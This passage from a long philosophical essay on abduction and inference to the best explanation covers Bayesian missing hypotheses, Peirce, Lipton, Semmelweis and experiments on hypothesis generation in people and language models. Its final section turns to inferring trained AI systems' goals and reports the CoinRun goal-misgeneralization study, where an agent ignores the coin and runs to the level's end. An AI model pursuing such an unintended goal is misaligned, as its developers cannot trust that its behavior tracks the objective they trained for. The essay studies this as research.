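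(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.0045 + 0.0054 + 0.0009 + 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 0.0608 ≈ 0.82

The probability of H2 falls from 0.50 to 0.09, although the evidence has not changed. The inquirer ranked the first three hypotheses correctly, and H2 is still 1.2 times as probable as H1, but her list was too short.

She might have noticed that something was wrong, because none of her hypotheses made the evidence at all likely. Even H2 gave it a probability of only 0.02, and the average for the three, weighted by their priors, was 0.012. If we call this average m, a newcomer with prior q and likelihood L will have a posterior of

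qL ÷ (qL + (1 − q)m)

When m is small, a new hypothesis could make the evidence much more probable than the listed ones do. If m had been 0.5, a new hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 could not have reached a posterior probability above about 0.18, even if it had made the evidence certain. Low likelihoods across the whole list are therefore a reason to look for another hypothesis.

Low likelihoods do not prove that a hypothesis is missing from the list. A fair coin has only about a one in a million chance of producing any particular sequence of twenty heads and tails, but someone who sees such a sequence does not need a new theory of the coin. The likelihood is low because she has described the evidence in such detail. If she records only that ten of the twenty tosses came up heads, the likelihood for a fair coin rises to about 0.18. She could also invent a hypothesis with a likelihood of 1,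 that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly this sequence, but its prior would be so small that the hypothesis would hardly matter. Even H4 would have a posterior of only 0.04 if its prior were 0.001 instead of 0.1.

An inquirer also cannot identify the missing hypothesis from low likelihoods. She would get the same 0.012 whether the truth is something she could think of in an afternoon or something that requires a new branch of physics. Penzias and Wilson kept investigating because the noise in their antenna was unexplained, but they could not infer from the noise what kind of explanation to look for.

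### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen turned this weakness into a general objection. In a phrase from his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, IBE may lead us to believe "the best of a bad lot." (Cabrera dates the argument to 1980, but Douven and Minnameier both cite the 1989 book.)

Douven sets out van Fraassen's objection to the usual textbook version of IBE, in which a reasoner compares the candidate explanations she has and infers that the best one is true. She will mostly be right only if the best of her candidates is usually the best of all possible explanations, including those she hasn't thought of. So she has to assume that people are somehow predisposed to think of the best explanation, and van Fraassen saw no reason to believe that they are.

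Harman's own wording avoids the textbook version's mistake. His premise is that the hypothesis explains the evidence better than *any* other hypothesis would. This gives the conclusion much stronger support, but nobody can know that it is true. Lycan's later version, which Cabrera quotes, requires only that no "available" competitor explain the facts as well. The reasoner can check this, but it does not cover unavailable competitors.

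The privilege that van Fraassen doubted is much like the one Peirce claimed for us when he said that a physicist comes close to the truth within a dozen guesses. But Peirce needed only a weaker form of it, because if the physicist's first list leaves out the truth, the tests will eventually show that something is wrong, and he can guess again. Someone who uses IBE needs the truth to be on the list when she forms her belief.

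One reply is to add the hypothesis "none of the above," which logically guarantees that one of the candidates is true. But the reasoner cannot compare this hypothesis with the others because, as Douven explains, it generally makes no definite predictions. The inquirer in the example could have given it a prior of 0.1, but she could not have given it a likelihood of 0.5 without knowing what H4 was.

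Alan Musgrave proposed a stricter rule in 1988, under which we should believe the best explanation only if it is also *satisfactory*. Lipton similarly required it to be "good enough." The inquirer could then have refused to accept H2 because it made the evidence so improbable. This is an improvement because it lets someone compare her hypotheses and still decline to believe any of them.

Douven points out that we still have no criterion for when an explanation is satisfactory. A minimum likelihood of 0.1 would have prevented the mistake about H2, but it would also prevent us from accepting that the coin is fair after recording every toss. A satisfactory explanation can also be false. Losses in the antenna's joints would have been a satisfactory explanation of Penzias and Wilson's noise, but they were not the cause.

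Cabrera also mentions Alexander Bird's condition that the best explanation should be significantly better than its nearest rival, which recalls Harman's phrase "sufficiently better." H2 would fail this condition, since it beat H1 by only 0.50 to 0.42. But even an explanation that is much better than its known rivals may be worse than an unknown one. If the likelihoods of H1 and H3 were ten times smaller, H2 would have a posterior of about 0.91, and H4 would still overtake it.

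Lipton and Stathis Psillos appeal instead to background knowledge. What scientists already know rules out most of the hypotheses that would fit the data before the comparison starts, so the ones they compare are not a random handful. Lipton includes this step in his account as a filter for plausibility. If the background knowledge is good, the short list has a much better chance of including the truth than van Fraassen allows.

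Cabrera, who finds this reply plausible, also gives an example in which background knowledge did harm. To explain the photoelectric effect, Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in particles. Almost all physicists rejected the idea for about twenty years because they were confident that light was a wave. They thought only waves could explain refraction and interference. In 1916 the experimental physicist Robert Millikan called Einstein's proposal a "bold, not to say reckless, hypothesis."

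Cabrera answers that inductive reasoning is fallible. If our background beliefs were hopelessly defective, every method that goes beyond deduction would fail, so the objection is not specific to IBE. Distrusting all our background theories would mean giving up on induction.

This reply is too quick, because van Fraassen does not have to distrust all of them. Background knowledge can be entirely true and still not suggest the right hypothesis. Penzias and Wilson were right about pigeons, cities and the atmosphere, but they did not know about the work at Princeton. Such knowledge can rule out bad hypotheses and may improve the chance of thinking of good ones, but the reasoner still needs some reason to believe that her list is complete. In a familiar field, she may have one. A mechanic who has seen the same fault hundreds of times probably has a nearly complete list of its causes. A physicist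 studying a new kind of phenomenon has much less reason for confidence. Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science in 2006 that scientists have often failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories.

Douven thinks it more promising to look at the mismatch between the premise and the conclusion. The reasoner has only compared some hypotheses with each other, yet she concludes without qualification that one of them is true. Musgrave and Lipton repair this by strengthening the premise. Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion. In his version, if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others, we may infer that it is *closer to the truth* than they are. This requires an account of closeness to the truth, and philosophers have offered several.

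A comparative conclusion does not depend on a complete list. The inquirer who preferred H2 to H1 can still prefer it after H4 turns up. But Kuipers's rule does not allow her to believe her best hypothesis unless she can be sure that no hypothesis she has missed is as good. Without that assurance, Harman's detective could say that the butler is a better suspect than the cook, but not that the butler did it.

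## Accounts that join generation and ranking

Harman's detective can be sure about the butler only if his list of suspects is complete, so it matters how he drew up the list. Two accounts, Mousa Mohammadian's two-stage reading of Peirce and Peter Lipton's version of IBE, cover that step as well as the ranking. Each starts from the enormous number of explanations possible in principle and ends with a single hypothesis.

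### Mohammadian's two stages

As Mohammadian reads Peirce, abduction has two stages. First, the inquirer responds to a surprising fact by using insight to come up with a few plausible hypotheses. Only this stage can produce a new idea, and it doesn't follow rules. The second stage does follow rules: the inquirer ranks the hypotheses by the economy of research and adopts the top one for testing. Abduction ends before the testing begins.

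Mohammadian names two forerunners. In 1982, C. F. Delaney described "two different moments" of abduction, generating hypotheses and recommending them. McAuliffe defines abduction as "generating and selecting hypotheses to test."

Tomis Kapitan is harder to classify. Mohammadian lists him under the pursuit reading, but Kapitan's entry in The Commens Encyclopedia includes both generating and selecting hypotheses in abduction. However, he denied that generating hypotheses is an inference, so he could not have accepted that generating and selecting them form a single inference.

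Mohammadian answers that worry by comparing abduction with deduction, which also has an involuntary step. The comparison suits guessing better than ranking. To rank hypotheses, an inquirer needs several of them and some knowledge of the resources the tests would take, which was not among the facts that prompted her guesses. Penzias and Wilson, for example, could have reordered their tests whenever antenna time became scarce, without having any new ideas.

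In his paper comparing abduction with IBE, Mohammadian describes abduction as the first stage of inquiry rather than "a merely formal inference." This view is easier to defend, because a stage can include quite different activities if they all serve to provide a hypothesis to test. But it does less to explain why Peirce insisted that abduction was a kind of inference.

The two-stage reading fits more of Peirce's sentences than its rivals do, partly because it includes both generating and ranking hypotheses in abduction and so can accommodate quotations about either. Only passages that put one of these activities outside abduction could count against it, such as Peirce's remark about a "subsequent choice" in the 1902 grant application.

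### Lipton's two filters

Lipton starts with potential explanations, his term for all the hypotheses that would explain the phenomenon in some possible world where our observations hold, including many that nobody would take seriously. He filters these first to the live options and then to the best of those. If the best is good enough, scientists may infer that it is true.

In *Eliminative Abduction*, Bird describes the second filter as investigating the live options and ranking them. Mohammadian separates the two. Scientists first use experiments to eliminate some live options, and if several survive, they rank the survivors.

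Lipton uses "best explanation" to mean the "loveliest" one, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. It need not be the most likely. His example in a reference article on IBE (2000) is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power," which is very likely to be true but explains almost nothing. A rule to infer the most likely explanation would not help scientists much, since they want to know how to tell which one that is. Lipton's proposal is that they judge how likely an explanation is by how lovely it is. Precision, scope, simplicity and information about mechanisms all make an explanation lovelier.

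One objection, which Lipton named after Voltaire, is that we have no reason to expect the actual world to be the loveliest of all possible worlds. Bird replies that scientists learn what a good explanation looks like from earlier successes, so the world has already partly shaped their standards. This is reassuring in an established field but less so in a new one.

In the first filter, scientists' background beliefs exclude some explanations, such as astrological ones. Contrasts exclude others, because scientists often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer has to cite a cause that made the difference. Lipton's example is paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, this may explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, but it cannot explain why Smith rather than Doe did if Doe also had untreated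 syphilis.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, which killed many women who gave birth at the General Hospital in Vienna. The hospital had two maternity wards. Medical students examined the women in the first, and midwives worked in the second. According to Bird, the death rate from 1841 to 1846 was 9.92 percent in the first ward and 3.88 percent in the second. Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the first ward in 1846, wanted to know why the rates differed.

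Comparing the wards ruled out several explanations for why the first ward's death rate was about two and a half times the second's. Some physicians blamed "epidemic influences" in the surrounding districts, but these would have affected both wards. Diet was similar in both. Overcrowding was worse in the second ward, because women had heard about the first and tried to avoid it. Any of these factors might still have contributed to the disease.

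Other candidates did differ between the wards, so they passed the first filter:

- **Rough examinations.** The students were supposedly rougher than the midwives. Semmelweis thought this trivial compared with the trauma of childbirth. He excluded the foreign students, whom he expected to be the least gentle, and it made no difference.
- **The priest.** A priest passed through the first ward on his way to dying women, perhaps frightening the others. Semmelweis had him take a different route, but just as many women died.
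- **Delivery position.** Women in the first ward gave birth on their backs. Semmelweis had them lie on their sides, again without effect.

By early 1847 Semmelweis had run out of candidate explanations. Then his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. When Semmelweis returned from Venice, he studied the pathology report. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, which treats the death as fortuitous new data, quotes his recollection that he brooded over the case until "suddenly a thought crossed my mind". The thought was that Kolletschka had died of the same disease as the women. The students, unlike the midwives, attended autopsies before they examined patients. Semmelweis suspected that they carried "cadaveric matter" on their hands, and he made them wash in chlorinated water.

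In 1847–1858 the death rates were 3.57 percent in the first ward and 3.05 percent in the second. If conditions had simply improved throughout the hospital, both rates should have fallen by similar amounts. The actual falls, in percentage points, were very different:

First ward: 9.92 − 3.57 = 6.35

Second ward: 3.88 − 3.05 = 0.83

The gap between the wards shrank from 6.04 percentage points to 0.52, even though the later figures include the first months of 1847, before the students began washing their hands.

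### What the case shows about ranking

Semmelweis's work supports Lipton's use of contrasts much better than it supports loveliness. Bird points out that Lipton never says what made the winning explanation lovelier than its rivals. It didn't need to be lovelier, because Semmelweis had eliminated the others. Bird calls this kind of elimination "Holmesian inference," after Sherlock Holmes, and thinks it describes the case better than Lipton's ranking does.

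Ranking by loveliness might even have misled Semmelweis. The leading theory of the time was that miasma, or bad air, caused many diseases. It could explain why childbed fever came in waves and was worse in winter, and why malaria was common near marshes. If he had asked why women caught childbed fever, the theory's scope would have counted strongly in its favor. He made progress because he asked the narrower question of why the two wards differed, and miasma could not explain that difference.

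Semmelweis still concluded too much. The effect of washing showed that something on the students' hands caused most of the difference between the wards, but not that it was matter from corpses. Bird notes that this part of the hypothesis was strictly false. Semmelweis should have doubted it, since women also died of the fever in the second ward, where there were no students to infect them. Lipton's article obscures these deaths by saying that almost all the women who contracted the fever were in one ward. Mohammadian also cites Dana Tulodziecki's finding that Semmelweis sometimes ignored available alternatives.

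*Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, another chapter of Aizawa's 2025 book, raises a smaller problem with the contrasts. Semmelweis knew that the death rate in the second ward was lower, not just different, which is why he kept the priest out of the first ward instead of sending him through both. Lipton could fix the problem by asking why the rate was higher in one ward than in the other.

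### A test or a belief

Mohammadian's comparison of the two accounts can be set out stage by stage.

| | Peirce, on the two-stage reading | Lipton |
|---|---|---|
| From possible explanations to a few | Insight produces only plausible guesses | Background beliefs and contrasts exclude the rest |
| Before testing | The inquirer ranks the guesses by economy | No ranking |
| Testing | Deduction and induction, after abduction is over | Part of the second filter |
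| After testing | No ranking, since one hypothesis should survive | Scientists rank the survivors by loveliness |
| What the process leads to | A decision about what to test first | Belief in the best explanation |

Peirce's and Lipton's rankings use many of the same criteria, including simplicity and breadth, but mistakes in them have different consequences. Someone who follows Peirce and wrongly ranks the priest first loses the time it takes to send him another way. Lipton's ranking starts when the available tests can no longer separate the hypotheses, so a mistake leads to a false belief that may last until somebody finds new evidence.

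Semmelweis's own tests fit Peirce's ranking fairly well. He tried changing the delivery position although he thought it unlikely to matter, and Peirce would have approved, since the test was so easy to do. But Semmelweis seems to have tried it out of desperation, not because it was easy.

### Whether a filter can generate anything

In a passage that Mohammadian quotes, Lipton says that his account also "sheds some light on the context of discovery" because the demand for a difference severely restricts the candidate explanations. But a filter can only remove explanations that someone has already thought of, and nobody has a list of all the possible ones. Bird, summarizing the first filter, says that scientists' imagination "generates all the plausible potential explanations" and leaves the others unconsidered. If that is right, the scientists have not filtered anything out, because they thought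 of only a few hypotheses and the others never occurred to them.

A condition can exclude almost every candidate without identifying the ones that remain. For example, only two whole numbers greater than 1 and less than 8,633 divide 8,633 exactly, but someone can understand this condition without knowing which numbers meet it. She can find them, 89 and 97, by trying each number in turn. A condition combined with a way of listing the candidates therefore does generate answers. For hypotheses there is often no way to list the candidates, and then the condition can only be used to check what somebody has already thought of.

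Mohammadian similarly complains that Lipton explains why the list of hypotheses is short, but not how anyone generates it. He thinks Peirce does better because, on Peirce's account, people use insight to invent hypotheses as well as to restrict them. Peirce at least includes the missing step, but calling it an instinct doesn't explain how it works.

Contrasts can still guide a search by showing what kind of hypothesis is needed. Once Semmelweis knew to look for a difference between the wards, he could have listed everything that students did and midwives did not, and autopsies would have been on the list. But he had known about the contrast for months without thinking of autopsies. Bird argues that Kolletschka's accidental death mattered mainly because it drew Semmelweis's attention to a difference he might otherwise have missed.

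### Whether IBE descends from abduction

Mohammadian summarizes the historical relation between abduction and inference to the best explanation (IBE) in a formula: abduction, minus the context of discovery, plus underdetermination, equals IBE. The subtraction refers to Reichenbach's decision to leave discovery to psychology. Carl Hempel followed him and ignored discovery in his influential model of how scientists confirm hypotheses. Lipton wanted to improve on that model, so he could claim to cover discovery better than Hempel while saying little about it.

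The other half of the formula depends on Mohammadian's claim that Peirce was unaware of underdetermination. P. D. Magnus argues that Peirce knew of it, because he criticized the mathematician Henri Poincaré for wanting to write down the equations of hydrodynamics and stop there. Mohammadian replies that Peirce was attacking a broader habit of declaring questions unanswerable. Peirce's example was Auguste Comte, who said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before spectral analysis began to reveal it.

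Alternatively, Peirce may not have needed to solve the problem. His pragmatic maxim of 1878 identifies our conception of a thing with our conception of its practical effects, so two theories with all the same effects would not really differ. Mohammadian answers that Peirce later counted possible effects as well as actual ones. Theories tied on today's evidence could then still differ.

That answer leaves Peirce with little use for Lipton's final ranking. If two theories differ in their possible effects, Peirce can wait for a test that separates them, and if they don't differ, he has nothing to choose between. Mohammadian adds that theories with the same empirical effects might differ in simplicity or usefulness, and that Peirce would have cared about this. He would have, but these look like reasons to work with one theory, not reasons to think it true. So Peirce may have left out a ranking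 after the tests partly because of his pragmatism, and not only because he overlooked a problem.

Daniel Campos, who objected that IBE mixes generating hypotheses with evaluating them, entirely rejects the idea that IBE descends from abduction. *A distinção entre abdução e inferência da melhor explicação* (2021), an article about his argument, calls his distinction between the two only partial and proposes a complete one. McAuliffe accepts the two-stage reading, agreeing with Mohammadian that abduction includes selection, but he also denies that abduction was a precursor of IBE.

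At the other extreme, Jiang's *The relation of Peirce's abduction to inference to the best explanation* (2024) holds that IBE is precisely what Peirce proposed. But Jiang also says that abduction concludes only that a hypothesis is possibly true, which is much weaker than what Harman or Lipton wanted to infer.

Whether IBE descended from Peirce's abduction depends partly on what "descended" means. Lipton's article describes abduction as an early version of IBE. Aizawa objects that McAuliffe never explains why this description is false, since a precursor need not be identical to what follows it. Mohammadian's evidence shows that Reichenbach had abduction in mind when he excluded discovery from philosophy, but not that Harman, who was arguing about enumerative induction, began with Peirce's theory and removed part of it. The formula is more convincing as a comparison of the two ideas than as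 a history of how one became the other.

### Selective and creative abduction

Lorenzo Magnani, another philosopher of science, distinguishes selective abduction, in which the reasoner picks a hypothesis she already knows, from creative abduction, in which she comes up with a new one. A physician who explains a rash as measles is being selective, since she learned about measles in medical school. The first person to propose that invisible organisms cause disease was being creative.

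Even selective abduction can add to an inquirer's *candidate set*, the hypotheses she is actually considering. A physician who knows a thousand diseases still has to think of measles when she sees a particular patient before she can decide whether to test for it first. That decision belongs to the ranking in Peirce's economy of research, which is easy to confuse with selective abduction.

Semmelweis's case falls somewhere between the two kinds. He already knew about autopsies, wounds and fatal infections, so he did not need a new concept. But he did need to make a new connection, because nobody had given him a list of causes of childbed fever that included students' hands.

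Gerhard Schurz uses the distinction to classify patterns of abduction, which he regards as special forms of IBE. He thinks the structure of each pattern points the reasoner toward a promising conjecture, so abduction works as a search strategy. Such strategies would fill the gap in Lipton's account if they could produce candidates as well as exclude them.

Schurz uses the example of a walker who sees footprints on a beach to show how selective abduction is supposed to work. Her mind unconsciously scans millions of scenarios, all of them stored in her memory.

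Aizawa objects that Schurz gives no evidence for this search, and no reason to think it covers millions of scenarios rather than dozens or billions. Aizawa suspects that Schurz inferred the search from a demand for justification, reasoning that since the walker ought to have excluded the alternatives, her mind must have done so unconsciously. But the fact that she ought to exclude them is not evidence that she does. The footprint might simply remind her of people walking, much as a familiar voice brings a face to mind, without her considering anything else.

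Search strategies can still be useful as advice despite this objection. A mechanic can deliberately go through the known causes of a fault whether or not her mind normally does this automatically. Creative abduction, however, requires a hypothesis that is not in Schurz's memory store, so the store would not be enough even if it existed.

*Strategies in Abduction*, a paper on medical diagnosis, separates generating hypotheses from selecting them for pursuit and from judging their probability, but argues that a physician can generate hypotheses well or badly too. It seeks rules for deciding when to look for new ones, how to go about it and when to stop. The physician controls these decisions even if she doesn't control the ideas themselves. After the priest and the delivery position had both failed as explanations, Semmelweis could have decided to stop testing old suspicions and look for new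 ones, though he could not have decided to think of the students' hands.

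## Experiments that measure generation and ranking separately

Semmelweis could have ranked the priest, the delivery position and the rough examinations in any order and still failed, because the students' hands were not yet on his list. To end up with the right hypothesis, an inquirer must have it in her candidate set and must then pick it. Her chance of success is therefore a product:

P(right hypothesis picked) = P(it is in the candidate set) × P(it is picked, given that it is there)

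Suppose a reasoner thinks of the right hypothesis half the time and, when she has it, picks it 90 percent of the time. Her chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she learned to rank perfectly, her chance would rise only to 0.5. If instead she learned to think of the right hypothesis 90 percent of the time, it would rise to 0.81.

Experimenters can use this identity to separate generation from ranking. When they give people a list that includes the right answer, the chance that it is in the candidate set is 1, so the score measures only how well people pick. Without a list, the score also depends on whether people generate the right answer.

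### A hint that helped people find a rule but not judge it

Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, tested both generation and evaluation in the same people. They gave 40 Berkeley undergraduates a short story about teachers trying to predict which of two children would win a game. In one version, the teachers saw the pattern once they lined the children up by height. In the other, they lined the children up by shirt color. The students then studied six blue blocks that sometimes lit up when they touched each other. The hidden rule was that stronger blocks light weaker ones, so the story about height hinted at the right kind of rule without mentioning blocks.

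The students first had to state the rule themselves. Of those who had read about height, 65 percent got it right, compared with 35 percent of the others. Bonawitz and Griffiths then showed everyone four possible rules, including the right one, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The hint made no clear difference to the ratings. The height group gave the right rule an average of 5.3, and the shirt group gave it 5.6. Even the students who had failed to find the rule rated it at 4.9 on average, well above the 3.3 they gave the wrong ones.

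The ratings suggest that both groups were equally good at picking the right rule once they had thought of it. If so, the height story made students nearly twice as likely to think of it (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9).

The experiment was small, so similar ratings from 40 people cannot rule out a modest effect on judgment. The difference between 65 and 35 percent also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the height group did significantly better at predicting which blocks would light up. The most convincing evidence comes from the students who never found the rule, because the same people still did reasonably well at the rating task.

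Bonawitz and Griffiths also showed mathematically why it is hard to separate the two acts by looking only at people's conclusions. In their model, a person samples a few hypotheses and applies Bayes' theorem to those alone. Let p(h) be her prior for a hypothesis, and q(h) the chance that she samples it on any one draw. On average, her conclusions will resemble those of someone who considers every hypothesis but starts with a prior proportional to

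p(h) × q(h)

A hypothesis with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 gives the same product as one with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, so an observer who sees only the product can't tell whether a person finds a hypothesis implausible or rarely thinks of it. Similarly, Peirce's physicist never mentions the dowager empress of China, perhaps because the idea doesn't occur to him, as Peirce believed, or because he dismisses it at once.

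### Why a person's own list is different

In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) start from earlier findings that people's judgments often come close to Bayes' theorem when an experimenter supplies the hypotheses, but that people make systematic errors when they have to generate their own. The paper's example from science is Kepler, who took years to arrive at elliptical orbits. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that he had failed to think of ellipses, rather than simply preferring circles, since he tried several other alternatives first.

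In their model, a person moves from one hypothesis to another, usually a similar one, and tends to stay where she is if the next one is worse. She therefore considers fewer alternatives when she starts with a good hypothesis than when she starts with a poor one. The model could explain a finding from the 1980s and 1990s that people judge a set of hypotheses less probable if they came up with it themselves than if somebody gave it to them. According to the model, people who came up with the hypotheses themselves would also have thought of rivals along the way.

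Dasgupta and colleagues tested a related prediction and found that they could raise or lower people's estimates for a category by naming typical or atypical members of it, without changing the category itself. The results only partly supported their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

If generating and judging affect each other in this way, the identity still holds, but measuring its two parts in separate experiments becomes risky. The identity uses the chance that someone picks the right hypothesis from her own list, and she may do better or worse with someone else's.

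### Diagnoses with and without a list

Researchers have run similar comparisons on large language models. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues tested eleven models on patient cases from the DDXPlus dataset for *Wiring the 'Why'* (April 2026), their survey of research on abduction in language models. The models ranked a supplied list of diagnoses in one version of the test and named three diagnoses without a list in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the eleven, had the right disease in its top three in 98.7 percent of cases with the list and 63.0 percent without it. The scores of the other ten fell by 38 to 48 percentage points.

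If the two versions differed only in the list, we could divide one score by the other:

0.630 ÷ 0.987 ≈ 0.64

GPT-5.4 would then have had the right disease in its candidate set about 64 percent of the time. But the versions were also scored differently. With the list, the model answered in numbers, so it could not get a name wrong. Without the list, a second model compared its answers with the key and accepted only "100% the same diagnosis." Synonyms and abbreviations counted, but broader or narrower diseases did not. A model that wrote "pneumonia" when the key had "bacterial pneumonia" would have been marked wrong, although it had arguably generated the right disease. This difference in scoring probably explains some of the 36-point gap.

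The length of the list also matters, and Salimi and colleagues do not give it. A random ordering of n diagnoses puts the right one in the top three with probability 3/n, which is 30 percent for a list of ten but 60 percent for a list of five, so 98.7 percent would be less impressive with a short list. A stricter score partly addresses this problem, since GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 79.75 percent of cases. That is more often than it included the right disease among three diagnoses it generated itself.

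The survey used 400 cases for ranking and 200 for naming. Chance cannot explain much of the gap, because the standard error of a 63 percent score on 200 cases is about 3.4 points.

### How scoring can hide the gap or widen it

The survey included two other paired tasks, and on these GPT-5.4 seemed to do slightly better without a list. One used ART, a dataset of very short stories with the middle missing. In an example from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The reader has to choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the right answer. The other task used e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes and effects.

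In November, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reused both datasets with later models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and this time found a large gap in the expected direction.

| Task (all scores in percent) | Choosing from a list | Producing an answer | What counted as a right answer without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, GPT-5.4, April | 98.7 | 63.0 | The same disease as in the key |
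| ART, GPT-5.4, April | 87.2 | 94.0 | Any valid explanation |
| e-CARE, GPT-5.4, April | 88.0 | 93.6 | Any valid explanation |
| ART, average of models, November | 84.5 | 38.2 | A match with the reference explanation |
| e-CARE, average of models, November | 82.8 | 47.5 | A match with the reference explanation |

In April, a model could have received full credit for writing that a horse had got loose during Alec's show, but a model choosing from the list had to pick the phone. The e-CARE versions were different tasks. A model with the list chose the cause of an event, while a model without it was given the cause and had to state the general principle that connected it with the effect. So these scores don't show that producing a hypothesis is easier than choosing one, and the survey draws no firm conclusion from them.

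The November scoring has the opposite fault, because a judge comparing answers with the reference could mark the loose horse wrong even though it explains the ending as well as the phone does. The November averages also include some very small models, but these cannot account for the whole gap. Qwen-3.5-27B, one of the larger models, fell from 92.0 percent to 52.7 percent on ART when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

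To use the identity, an experimenter needs to know which hypotheses are right. A diagnosis task usually has one right answer, while there are many good ways to fill in the middle of Alec's story, so DDXPlus provides the best evidence of the three, even with its strict matching. The November benchmark also uses DDXPlus, but it requires the model to question the patient before choosing, so its much lower scores don't show whether models have got worse at ranking.

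Some changes help with one act and not the other, as the story about height did. Asking the November models to write out their reasoning first made seven of the eight better at choosing between explanations in ART, but it often made them worse at open-ended generation. On one such task, GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7. But Qwen-3.5-4B's score rose from 23.3 to 42.7 on a diagnosis task that also provided no list of options, so having a list isn't the only thing that matters. Written reasoning seems to help most when a model can work from the evidence to the answer step by step.

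A wrong answer also doesn't show whether generation or ranking failed, as Salimi and colleagues point out in the November paper. A model may never have considered the right hypothesis, or it may have considered it and chosen another. They looked for signs of the right hypothesis in the written reasoning of three models, and found it still under consideration more often when the final answer was correct (a rate of 0.36) than when it was wrong (0.16). This is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer will naturally have mentioned it, and a model may consider a hypothesis without writing it down.

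The same uncertainty affects a test in which models had to name the group behind a cyberattack. The evidence arrived over four to six turns, and the models gave an answer after each. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs they named the same group every time, and only seven runs began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one. Peirce expected inquirers to guess again when a guess failed. The models rarely did, but the scores don't show whether they lacked a better guess or had one and ranked it too low.

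### What AI researchers mean by abduction

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, the AI researchers Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) distinguish weak abduction, which is generating plausible hypotheses without assessing how likely they are, from strong abduction, which is inferring or selecting the best one. Weak abduction is close to the generative reading of Peirce, and strong abduction is close to the justificatory reading. Neither matches the pursuit reading, because neither involves deciding what to test first.

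Imran and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it can be to apply the distinction. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German. When they then showed the model a conversation with German answers and asked for its name, it became more likely to call itself Pangolin, although it had never seen any of Pangolin's answers labeled with that name. They count this as strong abduction. But the conversation contained no list of names, so the model had to retrieve "Pangolin" from its training as well as prefer it to the other names. Retrieving a known hypothesis that fits a new case is also the first part of what Magnani called selective abduction.

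The paper also says that abduction is often called inference to the best explanation (IBE), a name that fits only the strong kind. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) is inconsistent in a similar way. It aligns IBE with strong abduction, but its discussion of the context of discovery says that "abduction or IBE generates hypotheses."

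The April survey traces this confusion back to Peirce, quoting his descriptions of abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. It calls IBE "essentially synonymous" with the contemporary understanding of abduction, and adopts a definition with two stages, generation and selection. This definition is closer to Lipton's account than to Mohammadian's reading, which also has two stages, because the second stage selects the best explanation rather than a hypothesis to test.

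Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, are more careful about the terms. They use "IBE" only for selecting hypotheses, and cite Peirce's remark about forming an explanatory hypothesis when they discuss generating them. Yet they tested models by having them choose among a hypothesis, its negation and "neither." Their test problems also follow Peirce's early theory. In one, all the things that were in a bag are white and some balls are white, so the balls were in the bag. Peirce later decided that arguments of this form were induction.

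Arthur likewise defines abduction as forming a hypothesis but gave 120 people pairs of ready-made hypotheses from ART to choose between. They chose correctly 78.8 percent of the time, and the models tended to reason at greater length on the questions that took people longer. This suggests that people and models find some of the same choices hard, but it doesn't show that they find the same hypotheses hard to think of.

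Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a dataset measures generating hypotheses or selecting them. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to do abduction, lists a dataset called UniADILR-HGc as practice in selecting hypotheses, but the November benchmark uses it to test generation. This may help explain why, as the survey reports, one earlier review found abduction the easiest kind of reasoning for language models and another study found that models struggle with it. Both could be right if they tested different acts.

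Better experiments would not tell us which act Peirce meant by abduction. Defenders of the generative and pursuit readings can both accept that people who fail to find a rule may still recognize it, and each can say that Peirce meant the act they favor. The results are more of a problem for the view that generating and ranking form a single inference, but its defenders can reply that deduction, on Peirce's analysis, also has separable parts.

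These experiments also measure ranking by truth or plausibility, not by which hypothesis to test first. The closest to Peirce's economy of research is a group of interactive tasks in the November benchmark, where a model chooses what to ask or examine before it answers. A judge marked each step as relevant or irrelevant to the right answer. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant steps fell from 52 percent at the start to 25 percent at the last point measured, partly because only the longer and often harder cases lasted that long. But relevance is different from economy, because a judge who knew the right diagnosis could well have marked a quick question that ruled out a wrong one as irrelevant, while Peirce would have approved of it.

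## Which reading could guide proposals about a trained AI system's goals

The researchers who tested language models on diagnosis had an answer key, but someone who wants to know what a trained AI system is pursuing usually has no key, and often no list of options either. Developers who use reinforcement learning score a system's behavior, not the goal behind it, and adjust the system to do more of what scored well. Several goals can produce the same behavior, so a *goal hypothesis*, a claim about what the system is pursuing, has to fit what the system did in training and also predict what it will do outside training.

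### Three goals that fit the same training

In a well-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward, and it learned to reach the end of the level reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

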